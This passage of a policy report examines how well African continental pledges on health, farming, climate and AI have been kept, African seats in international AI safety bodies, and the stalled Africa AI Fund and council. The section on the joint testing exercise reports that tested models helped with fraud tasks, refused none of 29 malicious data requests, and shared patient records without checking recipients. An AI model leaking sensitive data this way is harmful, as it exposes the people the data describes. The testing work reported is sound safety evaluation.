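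| Malabo, 2014: seven farming commitments, most for 2025 | By none of the 45 that reported | Scores rose, but spending lagged | Fairly good for plans and data, weak for spending |
| Nairobi, 2023: 300 gigawatts of renewable power by 2030 | Not yet due, but forecasts fall well short | Yes, too slowly | Weak, since many of the projects are older |

### Abuja: 15% for health

At a summit in Abuja, Nigeria, in April 2001, African heads of state pledged to set a target of allocating at least 15% of their annual budgets to health. Adebisi, Ogunkola and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent shortfalls in government health expenditure*, compared the target with what 52 of the 53 original endorsers spent. From 2001 to 2023, 47 of the 52 never reached 15%, and no more than three met the target in any one year.

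Namibia was above 15% from 2001 to 2008 and again from 2020 to 2022. Chad reached 15% only in 2004. Madagascar reached it in 2010 and from 2015 to 2017, but its share had fallen to 5.5% by 2023. South Africa has been above 15% since 2015. Cabo Verde first passed 15% in 2022 and fell below it the next year, according to *Beyond aspiration* (Adjagba, Novignon and colleagues, 2026). In 2023, only South Africa was above 15%, and Namibia was 0.01 percentage points short.

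The average share of government budgets spent on health rose only from 6.9% in 2001 to 7.1% in 2023, and the median share fell. Governments spent more on health per person, but mostly because their economies and budgets grew.

Other counts are more favourable. According to KFF, an American health-policy organisation, a 2011 World Health Organization review found that 27 countries had raised health's share of government spending since 2001, seven had cut it, and Rwanda and South Africa met the target. The Global Fund (2010), which finances work against AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria, counted six countries at or above 15% by 2007. Waruru (2025), in *African Countries Still Underfunding Health by as Much as 50 Percent*, reported that Rwanda, Botswana and Cabo Verde had consistently met the 15% target.

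Part of the explanation is that some reports use budget allocations, while Adebisi and colleagues used actual government spending. The Abuja pledge concerns allocations, so a government could technically meet it by budgeting 15% and then not spending it all. The spending figures also leave out donors' money, but they are still the better guide to whether health became a higher priority because they are measured the same way for every country.

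So little changed after the declaration that it is hard to credit it with much. Namibia was already above 15% in the year of the summit, and South Africa took 14 years to reach that level. A defender could argue that health's share would have fallen without the pledge, as agriculture's did. Nobody can test this properly, because nearly every African government endorsed the declaration, leaving no comparable group that didn't.

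Adjagba and colleagues project that 42 of 51 countries will still be below the 15% target in 2063 if past trends continue, but they think the target is politically useful for holding governments to account. Journalists and researchers still quote it after 25 years, with little visible effect on budgets.

### Maputo: 10% for agriculture

In 2003, at a summit in Maputo, Mozambique, heads of state pledged 10% of their national budgets to agriculture as part of a new continental farming programme, the Comprehensive Africa Agriculture Development Programme (CAADP). Samuel Benin, an economist at the International Food Policy Research Institute, reported in Rural 21's *The CAADP 10 per cent target* that, on average, seven countries met the target in the years before the programme and five in the years after it.

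Five governments, including Ethiopia's and Malawi's, met the target consistently from 1980 to 2020, so the pledge cannot explain why they started. Another four, including Mozambique's and Senegal's, reached it only after 2003, so the pledge more plausibly influenced them. Across the continent, agriculture's share of public spending fell from about 7% in the 1980s to less than 3% in the 2010s. The researcher Samuel Benin suggests that the pledge may have slowed the fall, which was steep in the 1990s. But the fall may also have slowed because there was less left to cut.

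The evidence is better for what came after the pledge, when governments signed national "compacts" setting out their farming priorities, usually followed by an investment plan. Because they signed at different times, researchers could compare countries that had signed with those that had not. *Impacts of CAADP on Africa's agricultural-led development* (Benin, 2016) made this comparison for 46 countries from 2001 to 2014. Farm productivity rose, but the effect on governments' own farm spending was generally negative, apparently because donor money replaced it.

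Makombe and Benin (2018) described another study by Benin, covering 25 countries over the same years, in which signing a compact raised spending instead of lowering it, though the effect faded as donor money came in. The effect on spending is not robust enough to rely on, since the same researcher found both a rise and a fall over the same period. The selection effect may also apply here, because governments that already cared about farming may have signed sooner. A compact with a costed plan and donor backing is also much more than a signed declaration, so even the favourable result is better evidence about the follow-up than about the pledge.

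Measuring spending was also a problem. Two official reviews put Ghana's average farm spending for 2001–2015 at 9.2% of the budget, close to the target. The reviews included rural roads and the costs of Cocobod, the state cocoa company, which funds itself by selling cocoa. IFPRI's *Ghana's ten percent agricultural expenditure saga* removed both, corrected the budget totals and got 3.3%.

### Malabo: a scorecard every two years

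In June 2014, African Union leaders in Malabo adopted a declaration on agriculture, separate from the Malabo Convention on cybersecurity they adopted there the same month. The Malabo Declaration kept the 10% target and added others, including ending hunger and halving poverty by 2025. Unlike the Africa Declaration on AI, it also committed its signatories to a review every two years, with peer review, awards for good performers and a report to the AU Assembly. The review clause, quoted in Lao's *The CAADP Biennial Review*, set the first report for January 2018.

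In that first round, 20 of the 47 reporting states were on track, according to Makombe and Benin. By the third, only Rwanda was on track, Syngenta Foundation's *The Malabo Ag Commitments* noted. In the fourth, the African Union announced that none of 49 states was on track. The final results, in the African Union's *Biennial Report to the AU Assembly* (2026), show that none of the 45 reporting states had met the targets.

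Fewer states passed in later rounds because the pass mark rose from 3.96 out of 10 in the first round to 9.40 in the last. A state that scored 5 every time would have passed at the start and fallen far short at the end. The average score increased from 4.03 in the second round to 4.32, 4.56 and finally 5.25. In the last round, 35 of the 45 states did better than in the one before.

The gains were uneven. Scores were highest for commitment to the programme itself (plans, coordinating bodies and supporting policies), where the average rose from 5.8 to 8.0 over the five rounds. The score for investment finance stayed between 3.1 and 4.2. Only Burundi, Ethiopia, Mauritania and Zimbabwe reached 10% of public spending in the last round. That count may be slightly too low, because the AU left out Burkina Faso, Mali and Niger, which were under sanction. Benin had listed all three among the consistent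 spenders.

On its last scorecard, Ghana's planning earned it 9.74 out of 10 for commitment to the programme, but agriculture received only 3.7% of government spending.

Regular scoring clearly improved reporting. The number of states with adequate farm statistics rose from 17 in the third round to 41 in the fifth. Scoring probably improved planning too, since 37 of the 45 states had completed the programme's steps, from drawing up a national investment plan to monitoring it. The declarations are easier to credit for this than for a change in spending, because governments would have had no reason to follow those particular steps without the programme.

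CGIAR's *Lessons Learned from Implementing the CAADP Biennial Review Process* reports that the reviews also prompted changes to policies and programmes in several countries, though underfunding and poor data limited them. Liberia's agriculture ministry wrote its own analysis of the country's scores, *Liberia CAADP 5th Malabo Biennial Report Analysis*, and compared them with those of its West African neighbours, which is at least a sign that officials read the results. But the AU found that some governments treat the review as a compliance exercise. Only 16 states had fully working bodies for mutual accountability in the last round, down from 18 in the first.

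Scores for reducing hunger and poverty also rose, though from very low levels. It is unclear whether scoring caused this. The scorecard covered the whole continent, so there is no unscored group to compare with, and governments supplied the data themselves. Some of the increase may come from improved statistics rather than actual progress.

In 2019 African leaders agreed to track domestic health funding every two years through a second scorecard. Adebisi and colleagues found that health's average share of spending was only 0.28 percentage points higher in 2020–2023 than in 2017–2019. The difference could be due to chance, and the later period includes the Covid-19 pandemic, which temporarily raised health spending.

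Leaders responded to the missed Malabo targets with the Kampala Declaration of 2025, which covers 2026 to 2035 and widens the aim from agriculture to the whole food system, including processing and consumption. Governments are to put its commitments into their national investment plans by 2028, when reporting to the Assembly resumes, and to build the reviews into their own monitoring by 2030. The AU kept the scorecard, so outsiders will be able to see whether spending catches up with planning.

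### Nairobi: a power target and a disputed sum

The first Africa Climate Summit, held in Nairobi in September 2023, produced a climate declaration, separate from the one France and African governments adopted there in 2026. The 2023 declaration set a target of at least 300 gigawatts of renewable generating capacity in Africa by 2030, up from 56 in 2022. Capacity was 72 gigawatts in 2023 and is on course for only 169 by 2030, according to the Mo Ibrahim Foundation's *From Nairobi to Addis Ababa* (2025). Kenya's own progress report gives lower figures, 63 gigawatts in 2023 and 67 in 2024, according to Oloo's *Kenya releases report on Africa's climate progress since inaugural ACS in 2023*. On either count, growth is much too slow to meet the target.

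Some of the projects behind that growth are older than the declaration, such as the African Development Bank's 2018 plan for solar power across the Sahel. The bank and the World Bank launched a large electricity-access programme in 2024, after the summit, but the timing alone does not show that the declaration prompted it.

The summit also attracted promises of money, mostly from foreign governments, development banks and companies rather than from the African signatories. Daily Maverick (2023) put the total at $23 billion on the closing day. Nairametrics' *Africa Climate Summit attracts $26 billion in funding pledges* (2023) reports that Joseph Nganga, one of the organisers, later gave a total of $26 billion and said it was clear where the money would come from and where it would go.

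Any such total depends on what the organisers chose to count. The list of pledges from SEforALL, an energy organisation that supported the summit, included Danish money for the Green Climate Fund, which finances projects worldwide. It also included a promise by the African Development Bank to invest $25 billion in climate finance by 2025, almost as much as the whole headline figure.

Two years later, George Manful, a consultant reviewing the summit, said that only a small part of the pledges had been paid. *Africa Climate Summit pledges flop as billions still undelivered* (Chebet, 2025) reports this as 0.5%. But the article also says that $1.09 billion was released, out of $26 billion in commitments or about $50 billion including pledges from side events, which would be roughly 2% to 4%. It is also inconsistent about the released sum in shillings, giving it once in billions and once in millions.

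Even the corrected percentage is rough. Manful called the findings initial, and Chebet does not explain how he traced the payments, so he may have missed some. Many of the promises were also for investment over several years, and one was for $500 million of credit insurance, which pays out only if something goes wrong. The figures show only that a reviewer could find a few per cent of the money after two years.

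At the second summit, in Addis Ababa in September 2025, leaders adopted another non-binding declaration and endorsed initiatives meant to raise $50 billion a year, according to Devex's *African climate diplomacy gets Addis Ababa Declaration*. Officials also decided to hold the summits every three years instead of two, to save money and leave more time to assess what governments had done.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

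The budget pledges are a harsh standard for judging the AI declarations. African leaders have promised 15% of public spending to health, 10% to agriculture and, in a separate declaration, 15–20% to education. Keeping all three would take 40–45% of the budget, so ministries compete for the same money. A national AI strategy costs very little by comparison, and is more like the planning steps under Malabo, which most governments completed, than the Abuja target. But those governments had a scorecard, and many had donors paying for the plans.

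Computing infrastructure is a closer match to health and farming, since it also needs large sums every year. Heads of state made the Abuja and Maputo pledges, and they have more power over budgets than ICT ministers do. If their pledges changed spending so little, a promise of data centres for every region deserves even less confidence. The proposed $60 billion AI fund is more like the Nairobi finance pledges, except that named donors backed much of the Nairobi money.

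Health and agriculture ministries already had staff, clinics and research stations in 2001, and their share of spending changes slowly from year to year. By contrast, many governments had almost no AI policy in 2023, so a first strategy or public data centre counts as visible progress. Change is therefore more likely, but it is harder to credit to a declaration because the spread of AI gives governments a reason to act whether or not they have signed one.

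Most of the AI promises have no numeric target, so governments would first have to agree on a scorecard. The Malabo results suggest they would choose carefully what to include. If the scorecard gave points for strategies and committees, governments would probably produce those first, and a country could score well with very little computing power.

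## African seats in international AI safety work after Bletchley

Signing a declaration can also give a government a place in the scientific and diplomatic work that follows a summit. After Bletchley, researchers began a regular report on the science of AI safety, and governments set up a network of testing bodies. Both have African members. If signing helped governments get these seats, those that signed should have seats that others lack. African participation should also have changed some of the work if the seats matter.

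### The International AI Safety Report

At Bletchley, Britain announced an international report on the safety of advanced AI. According to a UK government notice, it commissioned the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to chair the report. An interim version came out in May 2024, the first full edition in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. The report reviews evidence on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and how to manage them, but does not recommend policies.

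Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda have the only African seats on the expert panel that advises Bengio on the UK government's *International AI Safety Report*. According to the panel's membership notice, the 30 countries invited to the Bletchley summit each nominate a member, as do the EU, the OECD and the UN. Being invited mattered more than signing, since Mexico has a nominee but is not among the countries listed in the Bletchley Declaration. Members are also meant to promote the report's findings at home.

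The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) lists the African nominees as Nusu Mwamanzi of Kenya's ICT ministry, Olubunmi Ajala of Nigeria's communications ministry and Crystal Rugege of the Rwandan centre that later co-hosted the Kigali summit. Kenya's nominee has changed. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024) listed Mary Kerema as an interim nominee, and the UK government's notice still named her in July 2025. The notice may be out of date, and it also gives the South Korean member the Nigerian member's job title.

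The nominees comment on drafts, and a separate team writes them. In 2025 that team included Chinasa Okolo, then at the Brookings Institution in Washington. Two specialists in African technology, Olubayo Adekanmbi and Jane Munga, were senior advisers. The 2026 edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists the same three African countries on the panel. Of the three experts, only Munga remained, again as an adviser. No writer on either edition had an African employer. African organisations had a larger role in the outside reviewing than in the writing. The 2025 reviewers included the South African company Lelapa AI and Rwanda's Certa Foundation. Certa returned in 2026, alongside the African Centre for Technology Studies, the Equiano Institute, Digital Umuganda and Qhala.

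### Kenya and the network of AI safety institutes

The Bletchley governments had resolved to support a research network, but the network of AI safety institutes grew out of the Seoul leaders' agreement on AI safety science, according to the UK government's *Global leaders agree to launch first international network of AI Safety Institutes*. Kenya was not part of that agreement but became a founding member when the network first met in San Francisco in November 2024. KBC's *Kenya Joins Inaugural International AI Safety Network in San Francisco* described Kenya as the only African country in the group.

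Signing declarations cannot fully explain Kenya's seat, because Nigeria and Rwanda had joined the same Bletchley and Seoul texts and are not members. Unlike them, Kenya had a diplomat dedicated to technology, which probably helped. President Ruto appointed Philip Thigo as special envoy on technology in March 2024, and Thigo represented Kenya in San Francisco. According to Opoku's *What Kenya gets right on AI governance*, the post was the first of its kind in Africa.

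The network is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Kenya is one of its ten members, counting the EU. At a meeting in San Diego in late 2025, the members agreed to work more closely together, with Britain as coordinator, according to Digital Watch's *Global network strengthens AI measurement and evaluation*.

Members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes test AI models together, mainly to learn how to test them well. In a February 2025 exercise, they tested two models in ten languages with questions about privacy, crime and other risks. Kiswahili was the only African language included (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2025).

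The next exercise covered AI agents, which carry out tasks using tools such as email and file search. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested two unnamed models in English and eight other languages to see whether they would help with fraud or leak sensitive information. When a request was malicious, a model passed only if it refused outright.

Kenya wrote 10 of the 79 fraud tasks, on subjects such as phishing and impersonation, along with the simulated tools the models could use. Its team also translated the tasks into Kiswahili, marked the results and wrote a chapter about them. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* credits Kenya with helping to analyse transcripts from a separate cybersecurity test. Singapore designed and ran the language tests, while Britain, the EU and Australia ran the cybersecurity ones.

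In Kiswahili, the stronger model passed 51% of the tasks and the weaker one 20%. Their combined pass rate was 35%, compared with about 40% in English, a gap that could be due to chance in a test of this size. The weaker model refused none of the 29 malicious requests for sensitive information. The stronger model shared patient records for "research purposes" without checking who would receive them.

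The difference was bigger in the automated grading. Grades from two other models used as judges differed from those of human reviewers on 38% and 42% of the Kiswahili results, compared with averages of about 23% and 28% across all the languages. A company that relied on such judges would therefore have a less accurate picture of how its model behaves in Kiswahili, and might not notice without Kiswahili-speaking reviewers.

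### No functioning African institute

The Kiswahili chapter's byline is "Kenya AISI" (AI safety institute), although Segun and colleagues wrote in August 2025 that no African country had a functioning one. Their co-author Stephanie Kasaon, listed as working at the AI Action Lab, also contributed to the joint test, so Kenya may have relied partly on researchers from outside government.

The Kenyan government proposed an institute in its 2026 draft AI policy. The institute would test models, try to provoke them into unsafe behaviour and track incidents, according to Techpoint Africa's *Kenya’s draft AI policy is open for public feedback*. The policy was still a draft in September, when an official described its progress at an event covered in Kimaiyo's (2026) *Kenya moves towards AI policy as new report shows growing capabilities*.

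Omelo reports in *Africa seeks control of AI safety as Eswatini launches standards centre* that Eswatini has since launched an AI standards centre meant to reduce African businesses' dependence on foreign assessments. Setting standards for businesses is different from testing frontier models. No African state appears to have a working AI safety institute with its own staff and budget, whereas Britain's institute started with £100 million.

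### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

African experts have more seats at the UN, on the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The General Assembly created the panel in August 2025 to publish a yearly assessment of AI's opportunities, risks and impacts. Its 40 members serve from February 2026 to February 2029, according to the United Nations Information Center.

IISD's *UN Secretary-General proposes experts to serve on scientific panel on AI* lists eight panel members from African countries: Burkina Faso, Cabo Verde, Egypt, Ethiopia, Nigeria, Senegal, South Africa and Uganda. Of these countries, only Nigeria joined the Bletchley Declaration. Burkina Faso, Cabo Verde and Uganda have never joined a summit statement, so signing was not a condition for a seat.

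A country's national can hold a seat even when its government and universities do not. The UN's *Panel Members* describes Rita Orji, listed under Nigeria, as a professor at Dalhousie University in Canada. The Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence's *Preliminary Report* (2026) lists Tegawendé Bissyandé under Burkina Faso, but he gave his affiliation as the University of Luxembourg in the paper he co-wrote with Segun and colleagues. He can still raise African concerns on the panel, as he did in that paper.

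| Body | Who chooses the members | African seats | What members do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert panel of the International AI Safety Report | Governments invited to Bletchley, the EU, the OECD and the UN | 3 of 33 | Comment on drafts |
| International network of testing bodies | Member governments and the EU | 1 of 10 | Design tests and analyse results |
| UN scientific panel | The Secretary-General proposes, the General Assembly appoints | 8 of 40 | Assess the evidence each year |
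| UN Global Dialogue | Open to all UN members | 54 of 193 states | Discuss policy |

The first Global Dialogue on AI Governance took place in Geneva on 6–7 July 2026. It had no power to make binding decisions, but it could help governments agree on shared expectations, according to Research ICT Africa's *Understanding the AI Governance Dialogue and what it means for Africans* (2026). The think tank warned beforehand that African states would keep negotiating individually with the big regulatory powers unless they treated the AU strategy as a common baseline. Uruguay read out the *Statement on behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2026) for that bloc of developing countries, which includes most of Africa.

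Capacity-building, a priority in the Africa Declaration, was also the top priority for governments in written submissions before the Dialogue. No other group put it first, according to the ITU, the UN's telecommunication agency, which reported more than 1,500 submissions. The day before the Dialogue opened, a UN-supported network for building AI skills launched in Geneva. Its founding members include JKUAT, a public university in Kenya.

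That month, Africans also took eight seats on the new AI for Good Global Commission, with President Kagame as a co-chair, according to *Africa Takes Eight Seats on New AI for Good Global Commission* (Whitehead, 2026). The commission is too new to judge by results.

### Whether a seat brings influence

African influence is hard to trace in the text of the International AI Safety Report. The writers have full discretion over the content, and in 2026 the panel gave "technical feedback only". The report acknowledges its advisers but does not identify who suggested which passage. African advisers may well have supported the 2025 edition's section on the global divide in AI research and development, but so may advisers from Brazil or India.

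Bengio and colleagues narrowed the second edition to risks at the frontier of AI capabilities and left broader concerns to others, including the UN panel. They dropped the sections on the research divide, bias and privacy, despite any objections the African nominees may have raised. These changes moved the report further from the priorities of African critics of the Bletchley agenda, who had wanted more attention to harms from how institutions use AI.

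The report's influence on African work is easier to see than African influence on the report. Segun and colleagues organised their account of African risks around its three categories (malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks), and called the report the field's "gold standard". In September 2026, Kenyan officials and academics discussed the second edition at Daystar University, where the British High Commissioner spoke of the partnership between Kenya and the UK on AI safety.

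There is a stronger case that Kenya's seat in the testing network made a difference. Kenya wrote tasks that became part of an international test, and its reviewers produced findings about Kiswahili that other members could use. Its membership probably explains why Kiswahili was included, though the members also tested Farsi and Telugu, and neither Iran nor India belongs to the network.

Membership does not seem to have solved the problem of access to models. In Seoul, the network's founders said they would share information about models' capabilities and risks. At a panel in February 2026, fifteen months after Kenya joined, Thigo was still calling for African scientists to have access to models for safety research, according to Digital Watch's *Toward Collective Action* (2026). He was speaking of African scientists in general, so Kenya's own testers may have had better access.

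Critics see the few African seats as token representation. In May 2025 Wiaterek and colleagues wrote of "Africa's exclusion" from the network. That was literally incorrect, since Kenya had been a member for six months, but the complaint is partly justified because Kenya's seat does not give Nigeria or Senegal a say. Segun and colleagues also found that African stakeholders had limited influence over the global safety agenda.

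Kenya's supporters praise its record, which Opoku calls "a masterclass in deliberate, strategic positioning". *Kenya joins global elite shaping artificial intelligence rules* (Orwongo, 2026) credits Kenya with helping to create the UN panel and Dialogue, and with co-facilitating the negotiations on the Global Digital Compact alongside Sweden. The second claim is mistaken. Sweden's partner in the 2024 negotiations was Zambia, which has never joined a summit statement, and Rwanda had held the role during the earlier consultations. Co-facilitators draft the text and broker compromises, so the role was probably more influential than any African seat that followed Bletchley.

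The charge of tokenism therefore fits the report's advisory panel better than the testing network, where Kenya did work that others used. At the UN, Africans had real influence over the negotiations, but the scientific panel is too new to judge what its African members have changed. Okolo, by then working on AI policy at the UN, said in February 2026 that African representation on the panel was stronger than expected. She also pointed out that databases of AI incidents record so few African cases that a search for "Africa" brings up material on African Americans. More seats would not fix this, and without better records, African experts will find it hard to persuade a scientific panel that a harm is common.

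### Proposals for a regional safety body

Two groups of researchers want African states to pool their expertise. Wiaterek and colleagues propose starting with a temporary working group under the Africa AI Council, Smart Africa's advisory body. Existing African experts could staff it immediately, agree a regional position on AI safety and represent the council abroad. A permanent task force would then study how AI risks appear in particular countries and check whether models in use meet safety standards. As countries built their own safety units, the task force would become a forum for sharing knowledge.

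In addition to their proposed institute, Segun and colleagues suggest an early-warning system and an annual forum on AI safety and security at the African Union. The forum would not need a new mandate, because the Commission already has the task of holding a yearly conference on the subject under the AU strategy.

The case for a regional body is mostly practical. Few governments can afford their own testers, and many face the same gaps in language coverage. One team could test a model in Hausa for both Nigeria and Niger. But governments would have to agree on a host, share the cost and trust the results, and each may prefer an institute of its own. At the February panel, Thigo told African governments to "stop competing" and treat AI as a collective effort. Jonathan Shock of the University of Cape Town announced a smaller step there, a scheme to share computing power with researchers at other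 African universities.

Capital FM reported in September 2026 that Kenya would lead an African effort on AI safety (*Kenya to lead African AI safety initiative*). Thigo said discussions had gained momentum after a session between Ruto and Macron at the Nairobi summit in May. Kenya is the only African government with experience in the testing network. As leader, it would have to persuade other governments to share the cost of a body led from Nairobi while it was planning its own national institute.

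## What became of the Africa AI Fund and the Africa AI Council

The Africa Declaration endorsed an Africa AI Council and an African AI Scientific Panel, and promised a $60 billion Africa AI Fund to pay for infrastructure, companies, training and research. By early December 2026, twenty months after the Kigali summit, the council had members and had met. The fund and the panel do not seem to exist yet.

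### The $60 billion fund

There is no public sign that anyone has taken any of the steps needed to set up the Africa AI Fund. A fund first needs a legal form, such as a company or a trust account at a development bank, so that it can hold money. The founders then appoint a manager, and contributors commit particular sums in signed agreements and later pay them.

In January 2026, the fund was still "largely on paper", according to News Ghana's *Africa’s US$60 Billion AI Dream Confronts Governance Reality* (2026). It had no funding formula, no public timetable and no agreed split between governments, development banks and private investors. In May 2025, a Senegalese official had told reporters to expect nothing concrete before the next African Union summit, because it was unclear how the fund would be governed. A Moroccan representative was more hopeful, noting that someone had at least estimated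 the cost, but the Declaration doesn't break down the total.

Elsewhere in the article, News Ghana wrongly counted the Democratic Republic of Congo as a signatory and described the council's structure as unclear two months after Smart Africa had named the members. But later evidence supports its report on the fund. In November 2026 Akinwumi Adesina, a former president of the African Development Bank, called for a new $10 billion fund for frontier AI technology as the core of a broader $50 billion, according to Whitehead's *Adesina Proposes $10bn Fund to Put Africa at the Front* (2026). Adesina ran the Bank during the Kigali summit and would have had little reason to propose another continental AI fund if the first were operating.

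The fund probably has no contributors. Anyone trying to raise $60 billion from governments, companies and foundations would want to publicise the first one, and twenty months have passed without such an announcement. This evidence is indirect, and officials may be negotiating a founding agreement in private.

One reason is that many governments have little money to spare. Public debt averaged 66% of GDP across the continent in 2024, and more than 20 countries were in debt distress or at high risk of it, according to African Development Bank figures cited by News Ghana. The OECD's *AI governance in Africa* also lists fiscal constraints among the obstacles to carrying out AI strategies.

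Debt cannot be the whole explanation, because African governments do pay into some shared funds. The African Development Fund, the Bank's arm for low-income countries, recently raised $11 billion in its largest funding round. Twenty-three African countries contributed, 19 of them for the first time, according to *Statement From William Asiko*, a Rockefeller Foundation release. That fund has staff, lending rules and decades of accounts that a finance minister can examine, while the Africa AI Fund has nothing comparable.

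The Declaration does not give a period for spending the $60 billion. Over ten years, the fund would invest $6 billion a year, about seven and a half times the $803.2 million that 159 African AI start-ups had raised in total by June 2025, according to Qubit Hub.

The fund is also meant to pay for infrastructure, so its $60 billion size is less extraordinary than it first appears. Africa invests about $80 billion a year in infrastructure and needs $130–170 billion, according to the Institute for Security Studies' *Infrastructure a must to boost Africa’s artificial intelligence sovereignty* (2026). That sum is conceivable for a long programme of data centres and power supply, but it is far more than African AI companies could absorb soon. The founders would have to decide how much goes to infrastructure and how much to companies.

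### Money from other sources

Several other institutions have announced money for African AI since the Kigali summit. The largest programme is the AI 10 Billion Initiative, which the African Development Bank and the UN Development Programme (UNDP) launched in Nairobi in February 2026. The partners talk of "orchestrating" $1 billion a year for a decade, and UNDP (2026) said the necessary capital "already exists" among governments, development lenders and private investors. The initiative is not itself a $10 billion fund. In each country, the partners plan to study where AI could raise productivity, prepare projects for financing, and bring investors together. They will begin with five countries and aim for twenty by the end of 2027. In October 2026 they were still inviting funders to join.

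Much of the $10 billion may therefore be money that investors would have spent anyway. Some of it could still be additional, if the partners prepared projects that would otherwise never have reached an investor.

The programme also has its own origins. At the launch, Nicholas Williams of the African Development Bank presented it as a way for the Bank to use its strengths as a development lender (TechAfrica News, 2026). UNDP contributes through its AI Hub for Sustainable Development, which Italy promoted during its 2024 G7 presidency, before the Kigali summit. UNDP's account of the hub's launch describes a platform that connects African innovators with computing power, mentors and partners. The October announcement about AI 10 Billion does not mention the Africa Declaration.

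A link to the Africa AI Fund is more plausible for the fund that East African Community ministers proposed. They committed their states to a Regional AI Technologies Fund in the AI declaration they adopted in Kigali in April 2026. It would use public money to attract private investment and help local AI products get from pilot to market, but like the continental fund, it has so far only been promised. Six of the bloc's eight members had signed the Africa Declaration a year earlier, so its fund may have given the ministers the idea. They may also have wanted a regional fund because they had stopped waiting for the continental one.

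Most of the smaller sums are firmer. In May 2026 the board of the Africa Finance Corporation, an infrastructure lender, approved up to $100 million for managers of technology funds focused on Africa (Benamara, 2026, *Africa Finance Corporation Approves US$100 Million Commitment to Africa-Focused Technology Funds*). The money is for technology generally, so only part of it is likely to reach AI companies. Morocco's government plans a 2.5 billion dirham ($256 million) fund for start-ups as part of its effort to develop AI at home (Whitehead, 2026, *Morocco Plans $256m Fund for AI Startups*).

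Enza Capital, an investment firm in Nairobi, runs a private "AI Africa Fund" that is easy to confuse with the continental Africa AI Fund. It has a target of $60 million, a thousandth of the continental fund's, and had raised about $21 million by November 2026, according to Whitehead's *Enza Capital Reaches $21m First Close for AI Africa Fund* (2026).

| Initiative | Sum | State in early December 2026 | Sign of a link to the Africa Declaration |
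|---|---|---|---|
| Africa AI Fund | $60 billion | Promised | Promised in the Declaration itself |
| AI 10 Billion Initiative | $1 billion a year for ten years | Starting work, seeking funders | None |
| East African regional fund | Unclear | Promised | Possible, since six of eight members signed both |
| Adesina's proposed fund | $10 billion | Proposed | None |
| Moroccan start-up fund | $256 million | Planned | None |
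| Africa Finance Corporation | Up to $100 million | Approved by its board | None |
| Enza Capital's fund | $60 million target | About $21 million raised | None |

Some money came too early for the signed Declaration to have caused it. Cassava Technologies, an African telecoms and data-centre company, announced its AI computing centre in South Africa in March 2025, shortly before the Kigali summit. *Smart Africa Forms AI Council to Shape Africa’s AI Future* (Benamara, 2025) reports that by February 2025 the Gates Foundation had given start-up funding to Qhala, the Kenyan company that later helped coordinate the Declaration, to help Smart Africa write a strategic plan for the council. The foundation's larger grant, for Rwanda's AI hub, was announced at the Kigali summit. The summit may have influenced the timing, but Rwanda and the foundation could have made the same agreement without a declaration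 from 52 states.

### What would show that the Declaration raised money

Interest in AI was growing everywhere in 2025 and 2026, so funding might have increased without the Declaration. The best evidence of its effect would be a board paper or grant agreement that cites it, especially if an earlier draft had offered less. Officials could also explain how a stalled project restarted after the summit. A lender might finance a data centre because the Africa AI Council had recommended it, which would at least connect the money to a body the signatories endorsed.

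A rule that only signatories could receive money would reveal little, because it would exclude almost no countries. Tanzania and the Democratic Republic of Congo did not sign, so they could provide a small test. If the AI 10 Billion partners include either among their first twenty countries, signing was evidently not a condition for joining. Leaving both out would prove little, since the partners could have many other reasons for doing so.

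No public record shows that any of the money in the table passes these tests. The Gates Foundation's grant to Qhala has the clearest connection to the Declaration, but the grant probably influenced the Declaration rather than the other way round. It paid for planning the council, and Qhala and Smart Africa then helped draft the Declaration, which endorsed the council.

### How the council got its members

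Smart Africa announced the council in Rabat, Morocco, on 4 February 2025, two months before the Kigali summit, so the idea did not originate with the Declaration. The Declaration gave the council the support of 52 states, a dozen more than belonged to Smart Africa at the time.

Benamara reported that the alliance had planned to present the 15 members in Kigali that April. Instead, its Steering Committee endorsed the council and asked Smart Africa's secretariat to consult member states and draw up a plan for running it. The plan was due at the alliance's Transform Africa Summit, then scheduled for Kigali in July, according to CIO Africa's *Smart Africa Endorses Africa AI Council*.

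That summit eventually took place in November in Conakry, the capital of Guinea. Before then, Smart Africa held an open call for nominations, which closed on 12 September. More than 400 people of 57 nationalities applied, according to 35Nord. Smart Africa, the AU Commission and the UN's telecommunication agency ran the selection, and Smart Africa's board formally established the council in November. The members first met in person in March 2026, during a mobile-industry trade fair in Barcelona.

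### Ministers, companies and conflicts of interest

Seven of the council's 15 members are ICT ministers, from Algeria, Chad, Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda, Togo and Zimbabwe. Four of the eight independent members are executives at Google, Microsoft, the French telecoms group Orange and InstaDeep, an AI company founded in Tunisia. The others are the Gates Foundation's Africa director, Paulin Basinga; Vukosi Marivate, a professor at the University of Pretoria who co-founded the company Lelapa AI; Chenai Chair, who directs the Masakhane African Languages Hub; and Walid Naffati, who edits a Tunisian technology site. Nobody on the list represents a trade union or a women's rights organisation, two of the groups that Neema Iyer had said were missing from governments' discussions of AI.

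Egypt and South Africa have no minister on the council, although they, Kenya and Nigeria together received over 83% of African AI start-up funding in the first quarter of 2025, according to AU commissioner Lerato Mataboge, as reported by News Ghana. The selection favoured regional balance over the size of a country's AI industry, which is reasonable for a body meant to advise the whole continent.

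The companies' seats create a potential conflict of interest. If a government asked whether to build a public data centre or rent computing power from a foreign company, employees of Google and Microsoft, which both sell cloud computing, would be advising on a choice that affects their employers' sales. The same conflict could arise over the "Africa-first" purchasing that the Declaration promises. Microsoft's representative, Akua Gyekye, already deals with governments on the company's behalf as its head of government affairs in Africa. Her advice might be sound, but outsiders would have trouble judging whether it was independent.

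Smart Africa also works with some of these companies. At the Conakry summit where it presented the council, it announced partnerships on AI, digital infrastructure and skills involving Orange, Microsoft, Google and others, according to Biometric Update's *Major AI, DPI initiatives to support Africa single digital market unveiled* (2025). There is no evidence that a company bought its seat or that a council member influenced a deal. But an organisation with commercial partners may find it harder to publish advice that would hurt those partners' business.

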